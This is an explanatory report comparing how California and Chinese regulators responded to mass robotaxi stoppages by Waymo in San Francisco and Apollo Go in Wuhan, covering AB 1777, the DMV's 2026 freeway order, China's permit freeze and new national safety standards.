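Under *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able since July to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it.

Koopman, the safety specialist, did not think it mattered much that the notices carry no fine. He said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that there is some validity to the argument that tallying violations is motivation enough. He was more concerned with what happens after a notice. The DMV can follow up by demanding video and sensor data, which could lead to a proper investigation, but it doesn't have to open one.

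The quarterly reports could be more useful than the notices. The DMV exempts makers of privately owned cars from giving the time, coordinates and identification number of each immobilised vehicle, which implies that robotaxi companies must give all three. The agency could use the identification numbers to count how many different cars had stopped. Waymo has never published that figure for 20 December, and the reports will not include it because the first ones cover a period after the rules took effect.

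The DMV can also impose restrictions short of suspension. It can reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, exclude certain types of road or weather, or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company may ask for a hearing within five days, but the restriction stays in place while it waits.

AB 1777 also bars the DMV from renewing a permit or approving an expansion unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements on hotlines, voice links and overrides. Waymo is adding cities quickly, so a delayed expansion could cost it far more than a fine.

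### Federal regulators

No federal investigation or penalty over the blackout seems to have become public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes involving driverless cars, but a Waymo stopped at a junction without a collision does not count as a crash. NHTSA may have questioned Waymo privately.

The agency also handles recalls, in which a company reports a safety defect and repairs it. Waymo's mid-2026 recall dealt with construction zones. After the blackout, Cummings called for federal rules on remote operations, which suggests she thought existing oversight left a gap.

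Senator Markey's questions in February 2026 produced new information about Waymo's remote staff. A senator can publish a company's answers or propose a law, but cannot restrict its service.

### Why San Francisco could not restrict the service

A robotaxi company needs approval from California's DMV before it deploys driverless cars. It must also notify the local authorities in writing of the roads it will use, the starting date and the hours of operation, but it does not need their agreement. Mayor Daniel Lurie therefore has little authority to set standards for driverless cars in San Francisco, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) explained.

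City supervisors did not need licensing power to hold their hearing on 2 March. The hearing put the emergency services' complaints on the record and drew an apology from Waymo. If Waymo had refused to make changes, the supervisors' main option would have been to complain to the state.

AB 1777 has since given the city some direct power, but only in emergencies. The law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A burning substation clearly qualifies, but the city could not use this power to keep Waymo out of downtown for a month just because supervisors were unhappy with its record.

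In another blackout, this power might amount to a temporary ban. The law sets no maximum size for the area, so the city could arguably order every driverless car out of a third of San Francisco if that much lost power. That might be unwise once the traffic signals were out, because hundreds of cars would have to cross junctions without them to leave. It would work better to order the cars out in the first few minutes, or to order cars outside the area not to enter.

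### The Fourth of July gridlock

San Francisco's next well-known robotaxi jam, on 4 July 2026, happened without a power cut. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked parking for hours. Lurie said the cars were already struggling with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, some had stopped in traffic lanes, halting traffic and trapping the city's shuttle buses.

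According to the city, the immediate cause was therefore crowding. Waymo told KQED that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches, but KQED reported no technical explanation from the company. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said that when Waymos travel in a line and the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". That pattern would fit both this jam and the blackout.

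AB 1777's emergency requirements had been in force for three days, but they were poorly suited to this event. The fireworks show was planned, so it would be hard to call it a sudden, unexpected occurrence, though the city would have had a better case once traffic had locked up around emergency vehicles. Even then, a company has 30 business days to set up the arrangements after an official tells it they want to start sending messages. If San Francisco had given notice on 1 July, Waymo would have had until mid-August.

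A few weeks after the fireworks, Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, to ask for new standards, citing the blackout and the Fourth of July. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote. He wanted companies to prove before deployment that they could handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns.

Mayor Lurie had promoted San Francisco as the birthplace of driverless cars and regarded them as good for its economy, so his request was harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry. It also addressed a real gap in the state's requirements. The DMV requires companies to disclose conditions in which their cars cannot operate reliably, including some kinds of traffic, and to submit a documented argument that the cars are safe. Lurie wanted a more specific demonstration that a whole fleet can cope when thousands of people leave one place at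 once. Such a test would be difficult to stage, though a company could simulate it or start with smaller events. The letter had no legal force, and the state does not appear to have adopted the standards he wanted.

### The freeway order

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It made the order public on 17 November, so some accounts give the later date.

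The order followed two incidents on consecutive days. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

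The DMV said the cars' "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were there. It cited similar incidents on 18 May, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company's June recall filing listed over twelve cases of its cars entering freeway work zones that were closed to traffic, and that it later resumed the rides.

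Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out, fairly, that those on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The "largely isolated" description is hard to accept because there had already been a recall for the same problem, and the DMV had concluded that earlier corrective measures had not solved it.

None of this was related to the blackout. The DMV did not cite the blackout among its reasons, and it left Waymo's service unchanged on ordinary streets, where the December stoppages had happened. The freeway problem was also nearly the opposite of the one on 20 December, because the cars kept driving into areas they should have stayed out of, rather than stopping when they should have kept going.

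The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It also chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, to have the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

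### The November floods

The day after the DMV announced the freeway order, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Several Waymos could not get through the water and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo then suspended its Bay Area service. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the decision to the company, and there is no sign that a regulator ordered it.

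The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident registry, says the suspension began at around 11 a.m. It says one car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. If so, it had prepared better than it did for the blackout, but it still left cars on streets they could not get through.

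Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of another storm and unusually high tides. Waymo said it was acting "proactively", while Mayor Lurie said the company had agreed to the pause and thanked it for "their decision" (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Lurie had no power to impose the pause, but Waymo needs the city's goodwill and had reason to listen when he was telling everyone to stay off the roads.

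The early suspension suggests that Waymo had become more willing to give up a few days' fares to avoid stranding its cars. But a forecast storm is an easier test than a blackout caused by a substation fire, which comes without warning.

ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) gave no date for the service's return. The freeway order appears to have still been in force in early December 2026. The DMV had set no timetable for lifting it, and there were no reports that it had done so.

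## What Chinese authorities did

Chinese authorities went further after the Wuhan stoppage than California's did after the blackout, but they published much less. The national government reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for at least two months, and Apollo Go took no passengers in Wuhan for about four months. No ministry appears to have publicly confirmed the permit freeze, and by late November 2026 Wuhan's transport bureau had not published the findings it promised.

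Officials announced some of the measures below. The others came to light through people who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

| Date (2026) | Measure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Preliminary cause of the stoppage | Police notice |
| 2 April | Promise to publish the findings | Transport bureau official, speaking to the press |
| 14 April | Order to local authorities to inspect their own pilots | Ministry announcement |
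| April | Halt to new Level 4 permits | Unnamed sources |
| Late June | End of the industry-wide review | Unnamed sources |
| July | Gradual return of permits | Unnamed sources |
| 30 July | Mandatory national safety standard | Official publication |

### What officials announced

The police notice of 1 April gave only a preliminary cause. A day later, according to FintecDaily, the transport bureau promised that the authorities would issue a formal public notice covering the investigation's conclusions and the company's repairs. Outsiders could have used that notice to judge whether the repairs addressed the fault.

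On 14 April, two weeks after the stoppage, divisions of the industry ministry (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport met and launched a nationwide self-inspection campaign, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). They told local authorities to assess their driverless car trials "in light of recent safety events", supervise them more closely at every stage and improve their emergency response.

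The state news agency's report doesn't mention Wuhan or Baidu. The word "events" is plural, so the ministries may also have been thinking of a December 2025 accident in the city of Zhuzhou, in which a robotaxi run by the company Hello caught pedestrians under the car. But the Wuhan stoppage was much more recent, and people familiar with the April meeting later told Bloomberg that the stoppage had alarmed the authorities.

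The order applied to local governments, which run the pilots, not directly to the companies. A city following it might check how it had tested an operator's emergency plans, or how quickly its traffic police could reach someone at the company at night. A weakness of this method is that the officials who approved a service judge their own supervision of it. No city appears to have published its results.

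Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese motoring news service, adds that the ministries planned to evaluate the technology's maturity and safety at the national, local and company levels. Neither account of the meeting mentions a halt to permits.

### The permit freeze

Bloomberg first reported the freeze on 29 April, in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Its sources, who were not authorised to speak publicly, said that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. They did not know how long the freeze would last.

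The freeze did not stop existing services outside Wuhan. Companies there could keep their licensed robotaxis on the road but could not add more. Pony AI, one of Apollo Go's main Chinese rivals, said its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally. WeRide, another rival, said the same of its Chinese services, which covered more than 1,000 square kilometres, Reuters reported.

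Pony AI also said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. That is compatible with a ban on entering new cities, because a company can map streets and hire staff before it has a permit. The statement would count against Bloomberg's account only if Pony AI had received new permits in those cities in May or June.

Local governments also kept writing rules for driverless services. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, published measures on 30 April that cover paid rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, effective 11 May. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide prepared with language models, lists the measures but warns that it is not authoritative. If the guide is right, the freeze delayed permits but didn't stop the local work that would lead to more of them.

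The evidence for the freeze is good, though no official document confirms it. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, and the three ministries did not answer either agency's faxed questions. But Bloomberg's sources accurately described the ministries' April meeting, and neither Pony AI nor WeRide denied the freeze when asked. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, citing the magazine Caixin, also says that several robotaxi companies expanded more slowly after the authorities ordered the inspections. That would fit either a complete halt or unusually slow approvals. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% on the day of Bloomberg's report, which suggests only that investors believed it.

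The halt may have had exceptions that Bloomberg's account does not cover. For example, a city might still have renewed an expiring permit or let a company replace a damaged car with an identical one.

#### The earlier freeze of late 2024

Chinese regulators had paused permits at least once before. According to Bloomberg, they stopped approving them in late 2024 and resumed several months later, in early 2025. Residents of Wuhan had protested that Apollo Go's cars would take work from taxi drivers, and the regulators wanted to calm the public.

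Bloomberg also attributes that pause to a "Baidu-related incident", but the incident it describes is a protest about jobs. Apollo Go's cars had also stalled in Wuhan that July, and the map fault followed in August, so regulators may have had technical worries as well, though Bloomberg mentions neither event. Bloomberg gives no exact dates, so which pause lasted longer is unclear.

### How permits came back

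In July 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that an industry-wide review had finished in late June and that China was gradually issuing permits again in some cities (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, republished by The Star).

One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. The city had recently amended its rules to lower barriers to entry and explore opening its whole area to robotaxis. Trials by a new entrant in a welcoming city are fairly easy for a regulator to approve, so Momenta's permit shows little about how hard it was for an established operator to add several hundred cars.

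Nobody has published what companies had to show to get permits again. The requirements may have varied by city, since cities handle the pilots. The review may also have concentrated on the cities' own supervision, in which case a company could have become eligible again without passing any new technical test.

Two announced measures are unlikely to have been the condition. The new national safety standard was not yet in force in July. The three-level evaluation was probably not ready either, because in an industry plan issued on 10 September, nine central agencies still called for ways to assess the maturity and safety of automated driving.

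In July, the outlet Phoenix inferred from the draft national standard that Apollo Go would have to prove its cars could respond safely without a connection before Wuhan would trust it again. Phoenix did not cite a condition that the city had set. The demand is sensible, given that many people suspect a lost connection caused the stoppage.

#### What Shanghai now requires

Shanghai's new rules for driverless trials are more specific. They took effect on 30 October 2026, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises three requirements that bear on a mass stoppage:

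- If a driverless car gets stuck, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the company must dispatch staff to it within 15 minutes.
- The company must have one remote safety officer for each car, or at least one for every three cars if the authorities approve.
- After certain serious crashes or other events, the company must suspend operations immediately and report to the authorities.

These rules do not apply in Wuhan, and nothing published links them to the stoppage there, but they give an idea of what a demanding Chinese city can require. A fleet of 1,000 cars, about the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan, would need at least 334 remote safety officers on duty if every car were running. In February, Waymo had about one person for every 43 cars, though a safety officer's job may be more demanding than answering requests.

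The 15-minute limit would have been very hard to meet on 31 March, because a hundred cars stopped across a large city need close to a hundred people free at the same time. It is also unclear from the summary whether staff must arrive within 15 minutes or only set out, which could make a considerable difference to a passenger on an elevated ring road.

### Apollo Go's suspension and return in Wuhan

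It is unclear who decided to suspend the service in Wuhan. Apollo Go's customer service confirmed the citywide suspension on 1 April but did not mention an order from the city, as far as the reports show. Four weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said the service was suspended while local authorities investigated. Baidu may have suspended the service first and then needed permission to restart it, which would make both accounts right.

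The accounts of April also conflict. Customer service claimed early on that operations had resumed, and 王 wrote in a 26 June article that residents had last seen the cars on the road nearly two months earlier. Read literally, that puts the last sightings around the end of April, a month after the service stopped.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in counting. The headline of 王's article refers to 60 days since the breakdown, but 87 days had passed by the date of publication. If 王 wrote most of the article at the end of May, "nearly two months" would mean the time since 31 March. Alternatively, Apollo Go may have moved or tested some cars in April without accepting passengers. Both explanations are consistent with the service not having resumed.

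The Star reported that, from early July, residents posted pictures of Apollo Go cars driving in the city again, some with safety drivers inside. On 9 July, Phoenix wrote that most of the cars were still parked under covers in out-of-the-way lots. Both reports could be true if the company had begun testing with a small part of its fleet.

Phoenix's technology desk reported that by 3 August passengers could again book rides in the Wuhan Economic Development Zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. The company seems to have made no announcement. FintecDaily reported that users in the development zone completed their trips, but that orders accepted by the app in Caidian waited a long time without being assigned a car. The open areas excluded the busiest commercial districts and main roads of the centre.

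#### How much of the service is running

The road tests that 虎嗅网 reported in November make the August return look more tentative than it did at the time. Local officials said Apollo Go was still preparing for a phased return to commercial service. If so, it is unclear what kind of service passengers had been using since August.

The August rides may not have counted as commercial service. Chinese cities commonly require companies to progress from road tests to demonstrations and then to paid pilots. Jiangmen, for example, requires a minimum amount of testing and demonstration before a company can charge fares. Wuhan may have sent Apollo Go back to an earlier stage, in which it could carry some members of the public but not run a normal taxi business. The reports of the August rides do not establish whether passengers paid.

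The service may also have opened in August and later shrunk or stopped again. Or the officials may have been describing only the next group of areas to open. 虎嗅网 partly supports the last reading, because it reports in the same passage that some areas had gradually resumed operation.

As of late November, Apollo Go was at least testing in the development zone and was probably carrying some passengers in outer districts. There is no good evidence that it had returned to central Wuhan or to an area close to its former 3,000 square kilometres. The number of cars in use is unknown.

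### A national standard that was already under way

On 30 July 2026 China issued its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, numbered GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. Under Chinese law, companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard.

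The part of the draft most relevant to Wuhan concerns cars that cannot get outside help. Phoenix reported that the draft submitted for approval in June required a car to respond reasonably using its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Internet Info Agency wrote that a Level 4 system would have to manage risks itself, without relying on remote assistance for the driving task.

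Such a rule is meant to keep a backend failure from causing a hundred dangerous stops. It would not prevent the failure itself, since it applies to vehicles. Its effectiveness depends on what counts as a reasonable response. If an inspector accepts a stop in the fast lane, the rule would change little on an elevated expressway.

The draft was stricter about Level 3 cars whose drivers ignore a request to take over. The system must be able to move the car to a place where it does not hinder traffic and stop there, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). It would be odd to expect less of a Level 4 car, which has no driver to ask. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reported that the issued standard sets out when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how it must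 carry it out. The published summaries do not give those details. They also do not mention the rule on lost connections, so it probably survived from the June draft, but this cannot be confirmed from the summaries.

More generally, a driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Manufacturers have to make a structured case for this, stating each safety claim, arguing for it and supplying evidence. Independent testers then check the system on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation. A test of a single car could easily include cutting its connection, but it would be less likely to reveal what happens when a whole fleet loses its connection and the stopped cars block one another.

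#### Whether Wuhan prompted it

MIIT opened a consultation on the draft standard on 12 February 2026, almost seven weeks before the Wuhan stoppage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). The standard was therefore not a response to the stoppage, though some articles mention the two together. The consultation closed on 13 April, so people commenting in its last two weeks could have cited the stoppage.

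Even the additional requirements for Level 4 came before the Wuhan stoppage. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice from a Brussels institute that follows vehicle regulation, described them on 26 March as an appendix to the new text and listed 18 main changes from the voluntary standard. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), a summary of the draft that the ministry submitted for approval in June, also lists 18 changes, almost all the same as IGARR's.

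The ministry therefore seems to have added no new part to the standard after the Wuhan stoppage. It may still have changed the wording within a part, most likely in the rule on lost connections. Comparing the Level 4 appendix in the February and June drafts would show whether it did.

The standard will also take time to apply to cars already in use. Under the June draft, new models must comply from 1 July 2027, but models already approved have until 1 August 2028. If the final text includes that transition period and it covers Apollo Go's present cars, the company could run them for more than two years after the Wuhan stoppage before they had to comply. Wuhan could require the same ability sooner as a condition of its own pilot, and may already have done so.

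### The findings that have not appeared

Local officials' reported remarks in November were about road tests, not the promised findings. No fine or other penalty against Baidu appears to have become public either.

Wuhan's authorities may consider the investigation unfinished, although that would be surprising after almost eight months and a partial return to the roads. They may also have sent their findings to the ministries and chosen not to publish them. A rival such as Pony AI cannot check from the public record whether its own cars have the same weakness, though the ministries could have told operators privately during the review.

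A court case might reveal some of the evidence. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance under which courts can require an operator to hand over true and complete driving data when the court needs it to establish the cause of a crash. A driver who sued over one of the rear-end collisions in Wuhan could ask for the robotaxi's records, which might show whether the car had lost its connection before it stopped. No such case has become public.

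The government is also preparing rules that would make a future investigation easier. A planned mandatory standard would require robotaxi companies to report safety events to a national supervision platform in a common format. Officials sought comment on the proposal in March and April 2026 and approved the project on 30 September, with 18 months to complete it.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which China's legislature first considered on 25 August, would let police obtain a car's data after a crash while it was driving itself. It would also give the authorities an explicit national power to order a manufacturer to suspend a driving system like Apollo Go's if it puts road safety at risk. The draft had not become law by late November, and the published summary of its chapter on automated vehicles includes no duty to publish investigation findings.

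## Explanations for the different regulatory responses

China's ministries have not publicly acknowledged the permit freeze, and California's agencies have not said why they left Waymo's permits unchanged after the blackout. Explanations come mostly from journalists, academics and the companies.

The division of powers in the United States best explains why China's response affected so many more companies. It doesn't explain why California itself imposed no restrictions, since the state had suspended another robotaxi company, Cruise, two years earlier. The danger to passengers in Wuhan and the lack of a known cause for that stoppage probably account for much of the remaining difference.

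### The danger in Wuhan

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) called the San Francisco outage similar but "less dramatic", and noted that some Wuhan passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. Reports of crashes support that view. The Wuhan stoppage appears to have caused at least three, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which cites Wired. One driver wrote on the Chinese social network RedNote that the car in front had suddenly changed lanes to avoid a stopped robotaxi, leaving too little time to brake. The worst documented harm in San Francisco was a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

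Danger to people cannot fully explain the difference, because a worse accident in China drew a smaller response. When a Hello robotaxi hit pedestrians in Zhuzhou in December 2025, two people reportedly went to hospital, but only the local service stopped. The Wuhan stoppage caused no reported injuries but led to a national freeze. Hu suggests a reason in *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*, writing that one faulty robotaxi is "a product problem", while a hundred stopped in traffic begin to resemble an infrastructure problem.

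That distinction explains why Wuhan alarmed the ministries more than Zhuzhou did. It explains California's restraint less well, because the San Francisco stoppages also involved a whole fleet.

### San Francisco's outside cause

A Waymo spokesperson told Fortune that the failure of the utility infrastructure "was significant" and promised that the company's technology would adjust to such events. A substation fire is easier for a regulator to treat as a rare misfortune than a failure with no visible trigger. Nobody has identified an outside trigger in Wuhan, so in early April officials had little reason to assume that the stoppage would not happen again, perhaps to another company's cars.

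The power cut started the trouble, but Waymo's own procedure turned it into a backlog. Smith, the legal scholar, described the road conditions that evening as unusual "but still foreseeable". Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Shane Gusman, director of Teamsters California, a union that opposes driverless trucks, correctly noted that blackouts, wildfires, floods and earthquakes are all common in the state.

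An outside cause that is likely to recur also gives regulators a reason to ask more of companies. In a late December 2025 news report, Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require some proof that a company could handle an earthquake. California's new rules require companies to answer emergency officials faster, but do not require such proof. The outside cause may have made officials more lenient, though none has publicly given it as a reason.

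### National ministries and divided American powers

China's ministries could stop new permits in every city at once. No American agency could do the same, and Gioino wrote in May 2026 that the United States still had no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bipartisan House bill, would be the first such law, but it was still a draft at the time, and earlier versions had failed in 2017 and 2021. City officials have even less power over robotaxis, and Smith called them some of the best informed "and yet least empowered" people in the field.

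This explains the difference in reach well, because even if California had halted every robotaxi permit, Waymo could have kept adding cars in Texas and Arizona.

China's ministries have imposed national rules after a single company's accident before. Tech Brew reported that a fatal 2025 crash involving a Xiaomi car with assisted driving led regulators to tighten the rules for all carmakers and ban the term "autonomous driving" from car advertisements.

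The contrast is easy to overstate. Chinese cities run their own pilots, and permits came back gradually in some cities rather than everywhere at once. *监管如何影响AI发展* (Liu Jing et al., 财新网, 2026) describes both countries as large markets with relatively unified regulation compared with Europe, where a start-up may face more than 20 sets of rules. By that standard, the American system is not especially fragmented, but it is still divided enough that no single agency can freeze permits nationwide.

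The US federal government also has some power over how cars are built, and in 2026 it was considering loosening those rules. Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reported that American regulators might stop requiring steering wheels in fully driverless cars. The US and Chinese governments therefore differed in their aims as well as their powers.

### Cruise as a counterexample

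California could restrict Waymo within the state without the federal government's help. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet (about six metres).

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. KQED reported that the agency cited safety concerns and Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise had allegedly withheld part of the video, though the company said it had shared the material promptly.

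The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited four provisions of state regulations. Its grounds included that Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set length. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and the DMV listed the steps it had to complete before applying to get its permits back. Cruise then halted its robotaxis across the country and eventually stopped operating.

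California can therefore take severe action against a single company, but Waymo kept its permits throughout. The state had weaker grounds for suspending Waymo after the blackout, because no Waymo is known to have seriously injured anyone that evening. Waymo also openly refused at first to give the total number of stoppages, which is different from misleading a regulator.

Even so, the law does not require a serious injury before the DMV can act. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 over incidents that the company said had caused no injuries. In December 2025, the DMV could presumably have argued that blocking ambulances and fire engines made the cars unsafe for public operation, but it seems to have judged that the blackout did not justify a suspension.

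The Cruise case also makes it hard to attribute the difference to China being generally stricter than the United States. A 2024 news story reposted on the forum kbin described China as aggressive in approving trials and the United States as quick to investigate and suspend approvals after accidents.

### Taxi drivers' jobs

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Beijing was trying to balance safety concerns and public unease about jobs lost to AI against its wish to develop a domestic self-driving industry. The pause of late 2024, which followed protests in Wuhan, is the best evidence that concern about jobs can affect permits. In August that year, Fortune (2024) reported that Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in the city and planned to add 1,000 by the end of December, so local taxi drivers could reasonably have expected the number of driverless competitors to triple.

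Robotaxis could eventually affect a very large number of drivers. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to the Inquirer. Economists expected at the time that job losses might lead the government to "tap the brakes". In 2026 there were still far too few robotaxis to have displaced many drivers. If China had 5,000 and each did the work of three people, they would displace 15,000 drivers, or about 0.2% of the total. The effect could still be noticeable in Wuhan, where one company had about 1,000 cars.

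Concern about drivers' jobs explains the 2026 freeze less well than the earlier one. The 2026 freeze came within a month of the stoppage, and reports of it mention no new protests. Permits also returned in July, when drivers had as much reason to worry as in April. Concern about jobs may still have made a pause more attractive to officials who already had a safety reason for one. A September commentary on 虎嗅网 argued that the need to balance robotaxis against the livelihoods of taxi and ride-hailing drivers would determine how fast the fleets could grow.

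California's regulators faced pressure from workers too, including the Teamsters and groups representing ride-hailing and taxi drivers, but this pressure did not lead them to restrict Waymo after the blackout.

### What the companies disclosed

Waymo publicly explained its stoppages, whereas Baidu has not. This difference could have affected either government's decision, though no official has said that it did. Waymo had described a specific weakness and a repair, so California's regulators had less reason to suspect that every robotaxi company had the same problem.

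Waymo's disclosure was slower and less complete than some observers wanted. Smith argued in December that the company should be "much more forthcoming" about what had happened, what it did not yet know and when it had made each repair. In January, Waymo's lawyer still refused to say how many cars had stopped. Waymo kept its permits anyway, so keeping them evidently did not require full disclosure.

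Baidu's public silence does not explain the length of the freeze well either. The Star reported that when permits returned in July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause of the stoppage. Baidu may have explained it privately to the ministries, which would have mattered more to them than a public statement. Baidu's rivals had no failure of their own to explain, but they also could not expand until the review was over.

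### The responses side by side

The table includes the Cruise suspension because it is California's closest equivalent to a severe response.

| | California after the blackout | California after the Cruise crash | China after the Wuhan stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Written questions after 17 days | Suspension after 22 days | Inspection order after 14 days; freeze reported after 29 |
| Reach | No restrictions | One company, within the state | New Level 4 permits nationwide |
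| Published reasons | Public questions and answers, but no findings | Legal grounds in a public statement | None for the freeze |
| Uninvolved companies | Asked to answer questions | No direct restrictions | Unable to add cars or enter new cities |
| Duration | No restrictions | No set end; Cruise later closed | At least two months |

Regulators in the two countries responded at fairly similar speeds. The DMV suspended Cruise about as quickly as China froze permits, and in November 2026 the DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving within a week of the first incident near Burlingame.

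The regulatory responses differed most in their effect on companies that had done nothing wrong. Pony AI had more than 1,400 robotaxis by the time of the freeze and was preparing to enter new cities. Hu reported that its shares fell 5.5% after the news, while WeRide's fell 4.7% and Baidu's fell 2.8%. Bloomberg reported falls of about 2% for the two rivals and up to 3.9% for Baidu, perhaps because it took its figures at a different time of day. If Hu's figures are right, investors expected the freeze to hurt the rivals more than Baidu, whose cars had stopped. That is plausible because Baidu also has a large search business.

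Apollo Go's service was interrupted in at least one city besides Wuhan. Hu wrote that users in Dongguan had complained that the service had disappeared, and that the company was reportedly carrying out safety drills and vehicle inspections there before gradually resuming it.

Hu thought the freeze might set China's robotaxi programme back by a year or more, but permits began to return within about three months. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Some companies may still have lost more time than the freeze lasted, because they had to restart delayed applications.

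Whether it was fair to pause every company depends on what failed in Wuhan. If the cause was a weakness that other fleets shared, such as cars that stop in fast lanes when they lose their connection, the pause gave cities time to look for it. If it was a mistake in one Baidu database, the ministries delayed Baidu's rivals for little benefit. Outsiders could judge this if the findings were published. The DMV's approach to Cruise was easier to assess and challenge because the company knew the legal grounds and what it had to do to resume service.

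### Whether critics judged Baidu too harshly

Some people in China have argued that Baidu was treated more harshly than Waymo for a similar failure. They rely on a comparison published in FintecDaily alongside an industry insider's remarks to The Paper. According to that comparison, such stoppages were not unusual internationally, and Waymo's cars had stopped in San Francisco under a safety strategy that local rules require.

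Waymo lost about 22 hours of service, while Apollo Go lost about four months in Wuhan, though there is no good evidence that more cars stopped there. But the comparison, like several other accounts of Wuhan, wrongly describes Waymo's backlog as a required safety stop. The harshest response to Baidu came from Chinese authorities, so foreign prejudice cannot explain it.

The usual explanation is that the stoppages differed in how dangerous they were and how they were handled. Semafor made this point briefly with the phrase "less dramatic." Tech Brew gave more detail, noting that cars had stopped in fast lanes instead of pulling over and that some passengers found the SOS buttons did not work.

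The evidence that the Wuhan stoppage was worse is stronger for danger than for the company's handling. Some Wuhan passengers waited well over an hour beside fast traffic, and nobody has described anything similar in San Francisco. But Waymo also handled its stoppages poorly, since one emergency dispatcher's call to its hotline lasted 53 minutes. Smith, who rode in both services in 2025, warned in *Comparing Robotaxis* that the cities' different roads and traffic make some direct comparisons difficult. Part of the extra danger came from Wuhan's elevated expressways, but Baidu chose to run driverless cars on them and should have planned for a stop there.

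The inconsistency in the Chinese complaint could also mean that California was too lenient with Waymo, rather than that China was too strict with Baidu. Gioino took roughly that view, contrasting China's freeze with the United States, where robotaxis had driven into police scenes in Atlanta and Los Angeles.

### Effects on later stoppages

No published study appears to measure whether China's freeze or California's questions to Waymo reduced later stoppages. *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) compares Waymo in San Francisco with Apollo Go in Wuhan and examines how regional policies shaped the two services, but it came out in October 2025, before either mass stoppage.

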